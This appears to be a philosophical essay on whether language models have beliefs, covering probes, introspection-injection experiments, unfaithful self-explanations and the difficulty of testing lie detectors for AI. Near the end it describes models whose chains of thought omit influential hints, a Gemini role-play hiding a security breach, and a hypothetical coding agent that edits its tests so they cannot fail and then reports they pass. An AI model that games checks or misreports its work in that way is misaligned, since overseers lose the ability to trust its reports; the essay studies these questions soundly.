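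Beckmann and Queloz point to *grokking* as an example of grasping a principle. During training, a network may at first do well only on examples it has seen, apparently by memorising them. After much more training, it can suddenly do well on new examples too. Often the network becomes simpler at the same time, by measures of its internal complexity, which suggests that it has replaced memorised answers with a rule. If so, the same network starts out a little like Block's table and becomes something quite different. Its answers to the training examples would be right both before and after the change, so someone who saw only those answers would not notice it.

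### From a representation to a belief

A representation can help to guide behaviour without being a belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons in V1, an early visual area of the brain, whose function is to detect edges. When such a neuron fires, part of the brain represents an edge, but the person needn't believe anything about that edge.

Millière and Buckner summarise four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 for counting an internal state as something like a belief. The state should be *accurate*, meaning it tends to track the truth. It should be *coherent*, meaning that what it represents fits together logically. It should be *uniform*, meaning the same decoding method works across different subjects. The model should also *use* the state to produce its outputs.

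Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiments show why these conditions are hard to meet. They tested probes that other researchers had proposed for detecting whether a model represents a statement as true. Probes trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

This could happen if a probe's output does not depend on the word "not". Suppose such a probe classifies 90 per cent of the plain statements correctly. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value but leaves the probe's output the same, so the probe will classify only 10 per cent of the negations correctly. It might be detecting some feature that true statements in the training set happened to share, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind that appears on Wikipedia.

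The state that such a probe reads is accurate on the original statements. But it isn't coherent, because the probe labels both "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as true. It isn't uniform either, because the method fails when the sentences take a different form. And since a probe only reads activity, its results can't show whether the model uses the state. Good results on one set of statements are therefore not enough to identify a belief. The model may still have beliefs, because a better probe might find a state that handles negation correctly.

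The Othello model's record of the board does better. It is accurate, the model uses it, and similar probes work for all 64 squares, though only within one game. The bag of heuristics casts some doubt on its coherence, but human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and language models show a similar bias. So requiring perfect coherence would be unreasonable, and Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions probably work best as matters of degree.

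The conditions also help to distinguish beliefs from goals. Chalmers worried that an observer might find the content "kill humans" in a system without knowing whether the system wanted this. The accuracy condition helps here because a goal usually concerns something that isn't yet true, and a state representing it wouldn't change just because the world didn't match it. Even a state that met all four conditions might not satisfy Goldstein and Levinstein, who also require stable dispositions to act.

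### Is there mental content below the level of belief?

People disagree about whether a model would have any *mental* content if its Golden Gate feature represented the bridge but none of its states counted as beliefs.

Cognitive scientists routinely ascribe content to states such as those of edge detectors in V1, and treat them as part of the mind. Someone who follows this practice could say that a model with the same sort of states has mental content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious, saying in their post that having representational content doesn't entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Their caution seems right. People call an edge detector's content mental partly because it belongs to a creature that sees and thinks, and they are trying to find out whether there is any such creature in the case of a language model.

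Others doubt that these states have content at all. In the comments under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer also correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, compares language models to the controllers that keep industrial machines running steadily. Engineers also tune these so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller represents something very simple. This wouldn't refute them, since they don't claim that content is enough for understanding, but it would make having content much less of an achievement.

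Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, whose work Cojocariu draws on, hold that creatures without language are directed at the world but have no content. A cat can track a mouse's speed and position precisely without having any internal state that is true or false. They think content arises only through taking part in social practices that involve language. On this view, to judge whether a chatbot has content we need to know what part it plays in such practices, which we can't learn from its activations.

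Some of this disagreement is about how widely to use the word "mental", and people could settle it by agreeing on a usage. But that agreement wouldn't affect step 4 of the inference, which requires a state with the content that Madrid is the capital of Spain. A feature for Madrid, like a feature for a bridge, doesn't have that content, whether or not it counts as mental. A state that linked Madrid to Spain in the way described above would be a much better candidate.

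### What a readable sentence cannot show

Interventions can help show whether a system looked up the Madrid sentence as a fixed string or produced it from some record of cities and countries. Changing one entry in Block's table would change one reply and leave the others unchanged, whereas changing one square in the Othello model's record of the board changed its predictions about several moves. This difference doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the output.

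Internal activity can also carry information that never appears in the output. The Othello model outputs only moves, so readers had no statement about square E5 to agree or disagree with. Beckmann and Queloz mention features that seem to track how confident a language model is in what it knows about a person. A model might have such features even if its sentences sounded equally confident about everyone. And when a model names the wrong city, an experimenter can investigate whether it misrepresented the facts or represented them correctly and went wrong later, even though the sentence would read the same either way.

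Experimenters still have to choose which features to look for, and they usually choose ones that have names. A probe for *black*, *white* and *blank* can only return one of those three answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states might have contents that match no human concept, because training a model is so unlike the history of any animal. The state behind "Madrid is the capital of Spain" might track some feature of the world that is useful for predicting text and happens to coincide with being a capital in the cases people have tried. Readers would still agree completely about the sentence, but they could be wrong to assume that the state behind it had the same content.

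## What follows from internal states being hard to read

Researchers can record every number a language model computes while it produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", but they can't yet tell from those numbers what, if anything, the model believes about Madrid. Some people conclude that the model has no such belief, because nobody has found one. Others conclude that the model may well have a mind, because nobody really understands what goes on inside it. A third group thinks we should make no judgement until we can read the model's internal states. Whether any of them is right depends partly on why the states are hard to read.

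### Two kinds of opacity

Sometimes people can't read a record because they don't know how to decode it. Archaeologists found clay tablets in the script called Linear B at Knossos in 1900, and nobody could read them until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952. Many were inventories of sheep, oil and other goods, and they had that meaning even while nobody could read them. Similarly, a language model's activity might represent Madrid as the capital of Spain even though nobody can translate it yet.

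In other cases there may be no single correct translation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a man who arrives at his office and says that he left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or on a flat surface somewhere. Several of these beliefs might fit everything he would say and do, and there may be no deeper fact about which of them he holds. Smith and colleagues think that ascribing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best and "possibly underdetermined" at worst.

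More research would eventually supply the key to reading internal states if that is all we lack, but it couldn't settle what a state means if there is no fact about it. Even a complete map of the man's brain might not settle whether he believes the card is in the bedroom or only that it is somewhere in the house.

But this sort of indeterminacy has limits. On every acceptable translation, the man believes that his card is not at the office. If a model's state meant that Madrid is the capital on every acceptable translation, and the translations differed only over what exactly counts as a capital, the state would still be about Madrid. The indeterminacy would be more serious if the translations differed over whether the state concerned the city or only a string of words, like Frankish's two descriptions of the belief about Balzac.

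### Absence, presence or no verdict

Linear B had content before modern scholars could decipher it, so being unable to read something doesn't show that it has no content. A failed search is strong evidence against something only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose someone thinks it 50 per cent likely that a model has a certain belief, and that a test never reports a belief that isn't there. If the test detects 90 per cent of such beliefs, a negative result should lower her confidence to about 9 per cent. If it detects only 10 per cent, her confidence should fall to about 47 per cent. Researchers know roughly how well their methods detect the colour of a square on an Othello board, but not how well they detect beliefs.

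Opacity doesn't show that content is present, either. A file of random characters is as unreadable as an encrypted letter. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, is also hard to read, and its activity can even carry information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) fed nine sentences to an untrained network and disturbed its activity on one of them. A probe trained on the network's later activity picked out the disturbed sentence 37 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for guessing. Few people would say that this network had any beliefs about the sentences.

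The case for suspending judgement is stronger. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss a method that looks for internal states that function as beliefs, desires and intentions. They say that if this method were the only way to answer practical questions about language models, such as when to trust them, we would have to suspend judgement until we had better techniques. They see some merit in doing so, but think that studying behaviour offers another way forward.

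It seems right to suspend judgement about details, such as exactly what a given pattern of activity represents. But someone who can't read a model's internal states can still draw on its behaviour, some knowledge of how its developers trained it, and partial results from inside the network. The difficulty of reading those states would justify having no opinion at all only if this other evidence were worthless, or if nobody could tell whether it counted for or against mental content.

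### Brains are hard to read too

No neuroscientist can tell from a commuter's brain what she believes about Madrid. In some ways the commuter is harder to read than the model. In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis imagined working out what a man believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him, but said this was not a real-life task, largely because nobody has all those facts. Chalmers points out that we can come close to having them for an AI system. We can know exactly what the system computes and what it would compute in other conditions. Researchers can also run a model a thousand times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person.

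If unreadable internal states were a reason to deny that models have beliefs, they would also be a reason to deny that people do. The usual answer is that each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can have beliefs, and other people have brains of the same kind. Like us, they also reached for cups and looked for hidden toys before they could talk. So when a neighbour says it is raining and picks up an umbrella, her words and actions probably have the same sort of cause as ours would.

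This is a real reason for treating the cases differently, but a limited one, because it generalises from one example and doesn't identify which features of a human being matter. People ascribed beliefs to each other long before they knew that the brain played a major part in having them. Aristotle, for example, thought that the brain cooled the blood. Nor does the fact that brains have beliefs show that nothing else can. Even Searle allowed that a Martian with a different chemistry might think.

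Shared biology also helps us work out what other creatures want. Smith and colleagues observe that we can be fairly sure about an animal's basic drives, such as feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. If a hungry dog walks round a fence to a bowl, we can infer that it believes there is food in the bowl. We are often unsure about both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so its behaviour fits many more combinations of the two than the dog's does.

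Suppose Searle's Martian landed, learned English by talking to people, and soon answered questions about its home planet. It would share none of our biology, but we would have good reason to think it had beliefs, because it could not have copied its answers from us. A language model's answers about Spain are harder to assess because people had already written so much about Spain. Where a speaker's words come from seems to matter at least as much here as what the speaker is made of.

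### How strongly readable output counts

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that a model has mental content, and let $R$ be the fact that it produces readable, apt answers. Suppose that someone's confidence in $C$ is 20 per cent before she takes its answers into account. She thinks that a model with mental content would be 99 per cent likely to produce such answers. But she also thinks that one without it would be 95 per cent likely to, because its developers trained it on human text. Then

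$$P(C \mid R) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.20}{0.99 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.198}{0.958} \approx 20.7\%$$

The answers have barely changed her mind. Her conclusion would be very different if she thought that a model without mental content was unlikely to produce them:

| Chance of such answers without mental content | Her confidence in mental content afterwards |
|---|---|
| 95% | 20.7% |
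| 50% | 33.1% |
| 10% | 71.2% |
| 1% | 96.1% |

The figures are illustrative rather than measured. They show that two people can start with the same prior, read the same conversation and agree about every sentence in it, yet end up at 21 and 96 per cent.

The main argument for a figure like 95 per cent is that training would produce signs of a mind whether or not the model had one. People who write about Spain usually have beliefs about it, which shape what they write, and training rewards a model for continuing their text in the same way. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch made a similar point about feelings in their 2023 essay *What Has Feelings?*. Researchers look for behavioural markers of pain in animals, such as tending a wound. A crab that tends a wound is unlikely to be imitating people, because it has never read what they say about pain. A language model has learned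 from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, so if it writes like someone in pain, that is much weaker evidence.

The same goes for talk about one's own thoughts. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that models learn from text in which people describe their inner lives, and that this gives models a "playbook" for acting as if they could describe their own.

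Imitation weakens the evidence, but it doesn't show that the model lacks beliefs, since schoolchildren also learn that Madrid is the capital of Spain by hearing or reading it.

Justifying a figure like 1 per cent would require an argument that only something with mental content could give such answers. Someone playing chess by post in 1850 had such an argument, because they knew from experience that only a person could have chosen the moves. For a language model, someone would have to show that training on text can't produce this performance without also producing states about the world. The Othello model's record of the board is some evidence for this.

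How much support it gives depends on what "mental content" means. If any internal state that represents the world and guides the output is enough, a system with no such states may well be unlikely to solve a long series of unfamiliar problems. If mental content requires conscious experience, the Othello result gives little reason to think that a model without it would do worse. So an argument for the 1 per cent figure that relies on the first sense doesn't show that the model is 96 per cent likely to have a mind in the second. The 20 per cent prior would probably differ between the two senses as well.

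It also depends on which output counts as $R$. For the Madrid sentence alone, even 95 per cent may be too low, since a quiz program could display the sentence every time.

### When a model describes its own working

It might seem easier to ask the model what is going on inside it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one process estimated the sum roughly while another, running in parallel, used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. If the estimate puts the sum somewhere from 88 to 97, for example, only 95 fits both results.

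When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Any reader can follow this explanation, and the method does give 95, but the researchers found a different process inside the model. Presumably the model gave this explanation because people often explain addition that way.

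The tracing is open to question because, as Friedman and Duede explain, researchers replace parts of the network with simpler parts trained to behave the same way, so they are studying an approximation of the model. But if the tracing is even roughly right, readers can agree completely about a model's account of its own process and be misled about that process. The model may still have had contentful states. On the researchers' account, some of its activity tracked the size of the sum and some tracked its last digit, although its explanation mentioned carrying instead.

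People also make mistakes about why they chose something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nobody concludes from this that they had no beliefs about stockings.

The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers can omit what influenced the answer, even though it might seem more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another group at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint had led a model to change its answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned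 it in about 25 per cent of these cases, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's model R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the rates may well differ in newer ones. Chalmers adds that even an accurate chain of thought is likely to leave out many of the attitudes that mattered.

Still, a chain of thought is more than a report, because the model's later words depend on its earlier ones. Smith and colleagues say that current models struggle to carry out complicated plans unless they write them down. If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, what it writes is probably part of how it does the task. But the model could add 36 and 59 without writing anything first, so its explanation didn't have to match what it had done.

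### Changing a state and asking about it

It is usually hard to check what a model says about its internal states, because nobody knows independently what those states are. Lindsey avoided this problem by creating a state himself. He asked a model about a word, such as "bread", recorded its activity, and subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern associated with bread. Then, in an unrelated conversation, he told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed one.

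Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. To succeed, it had to identify the right concept and report detecting a thought before it had used the word, since otherwise it might have inferred the concept from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Some failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

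These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection, that the model reports 20 per cent of injections, and that its true false-alarm rate is 3 per cent, which is fairly compatible with seeing no false alarms in 100 trials. Then the chance that a trial contained an injection is about 87 per cent after a "yes" ($0.20/0.23$) and about 45 per cent after a "no" ($0.80/1.77$).

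Other groups have since run versions of the experiment on models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two very large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, stopped the injection before asking the model about it, so the model had to rely on traces left by earlier text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined which parts of a network produce the reports, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

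| Model | Said "yes" after an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, after reading a document on how introspection could work | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, with its tendency to refuse requests suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

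The figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B are average probabilities of "yes" rather than counts of answers. The false-alarm rates of zero for the two largest models come from small samples. If the true rate were 5 per cent, thirty trials would still produce no false alarms about a fifth of the time.

The rates also depend heavily on the wording, and the document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate. Training affects them too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma's base version claimed to detect a thought in 42 per cent of trials with no injection, about as often as in trials with one. Suppressing refusals made the fully trained version report many more real injections, so some of its denials seem to come from having learned to deny that it has thoughts. A chatbot's statement that it has no beliefs may therefore reflect its training more than its states.

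Even when a model correctly reports that a concept has been injected, it often names the wrong one. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3-235B named the right concept at most 14 per cent of the time, and that about three-quarters of its wrong answers were "apple". They think the model detects a disturbance and then guesses its content. They also asked it absurd questions at a setting where it often detected injections. It answered yes in 29 per cent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported detecting injected thoughts of its own more often than it gave either of these answers, so a general tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect.

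Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect changes to their own states as such. They added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its activations. Four models often mistook these trials for injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number passed a threshold could also detect injections, but we wouldn't call that self-knowledge. By contrast, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports a change and where it locates the change, and argues that the network processes information about its own state before it answers.

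Some models fail to report changes to their internal states even when probes can detect them. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara tested eight smaller models, and none distinguished real changes from sham ones better than chance. Yet probes on two of them detected the changes with 75 and 96 per cent accuracy. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour. Probes could still detect the state at the point where the model formed its answer, but the model didn't report it more often than expected from matched controls, apart from one small exception of 2.2 percentage points.

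Rubin and colleagues show that how well a model can locate a disturbance also depends on the layer where it is made. When they disturbed one of nine sentences at the earliest layer of a trained model, the model identified the sentence 89.6 per cent of the time and a probe did so 99.1 per cent of the time. When they disturbed a sentence a few layers later, the model's score fell to 37.7 per cent. They add that the location is so easy to read from the network's activity that the model could report it correctly without any wider access to what the network is doing.

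Researchers can also study self-knowledge without injecting anything, by testing whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider could. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the results mixed. In one study, a model trained to predict its own choices predicted them better than a second model trained on records of those choices. In another, models' judgements about which sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

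These experiments suggest that some reports depend on internal states, but that asking a model is not yet a reliable way to find out what those states represent. They also show that a state can affect behaviour without appearing in a report, so a model's failure to report a belief would be poor evidence that it had none. The injected patterns stood for concepts such as bread, and correctly reporting such a pattern does not show that a model believes anything about bread.

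### Reading attitudes from the inside

Chalmers wants to rely less on what models say about themselves. He proposes *propositional interpretability*, a research programme that aims to identify a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes from facts about how it works. The long-term goal is a *thought log*, a record of these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning the game, then a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

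He admits that no current method comes close. One experiment he discusses resembles the imagined test of moving Spain's capital to Barcelona. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests the researchers had changed more than one sentence. But when the text began "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The method also has to start from a fact the researchers have already chosen, so it couldn't reveal a belief that nobody had thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which break activity down into features, can reveal things researchers didn't expect, but they mostly find concepts rather than whole propositions. Few of these methods can distinguish a belief from a goal.

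Friedman and Duede think that even a probe that separates true statements from false ones may not be tracking truth. It might be tracking what experts widely believe, or what sounds reasonable, because these labels would fit nearly all the same statements. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model *believes* what it represents as true. The model might only *accept* it, which means treating it as settled for some purpose. For example, a barrister may take her client's innocence for granted in court without believing in it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to another, while what someone accepts varies with what is at stake. To tell belief from acceptance, we have to change the evidence and the stakes and see how the model responds.

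Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin with what models do across many kinds of conversation, with different tools, prompts and histories, and to use those observations to guide their study of the models' internals. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, in which someone who studied a single ostrich feather would never discover flight. She would have to watch birds fly before she could ask what feathers contribute.

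Smolin and Wilder already did some of this when they varied the stakes of a decision. They found that the best models had stable degrees of belief, which looks more like belief than acceptance, but a model that was just applying the rule in the prompt could have produced the same pattern.

The argument is convincing against relying on one probe and one set of sentences, but less so as a reason to put behaviour first in every case. Experimenters can run a probe in all the settings that Friedman and Duede recommend and check whether the state it reads changes with the stakes. They can also test statements on which the rival labels differ, such as a false claim that experts used to accept. Behavioural evidence is limited too, since no conversation within the limits of Block's table would distinguish it from a person. Friedman and Duede accept a role for internal methods, and Chalmers wants to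 know how a system would act in other circumstances, so their disagreement is largely about where to start.

### The trouble with testing a lie detector

Developers would like a probe that detects when a model is lying to them. To test one, they need examples where they already know whether the model is being honest. But whether someone is lying depends on what they believe. Smith and colleagues argue that this makes the test circular, or nearly so, because researchers must know the model's beliefs before they can check a tool meant to reveal them.

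They give two examples involving Google's Gemini models. In one, the instructions told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and they found it hard to make it say anything else. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They suspect that the original instructions had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false statement was honest.

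In the other example, Gemini was asked to play a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. It assured him that everything was secure, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice as a novelist might. When told it could stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to being Gemini. So it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone.

Every reader understands "I am Qwen" and "this facility is secure", and anyone who knows the facts can see that both are false. But readers can't tell from the sentences whether either one is a lie, a mistake or a line in a story, because those differ only in the attitudes behind them. If researchers label the Qwen case as a lie when it was a mistake, they will train or test their detector on a mistake instead of a lie.

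Some circularity of this kind is normal in science. Nobody had a reliable thermometer to check the first thermometers against, so people compared different instruments and looked for readings that agreed. Researchers could likewise compare probes, answers to reworded questions and choices in different settings, and trust an ascription more when the results agreed. This works less well for deception, because a model keeping up a lie would also give consistent answers to follow-up questions.

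Smith and colleagues think agents may offer better evidence than chatbots, because a system that can only talk has no actions to compare with its words. Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests pass just after editing them so that they can't fail. The edit is some evidence that the agent represented the tests as failing, but it isn't conclusive, because the agent might have learned to make such edits without representing anything about what its user would believe. To find out, researchers would have to vary what the user knows and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.
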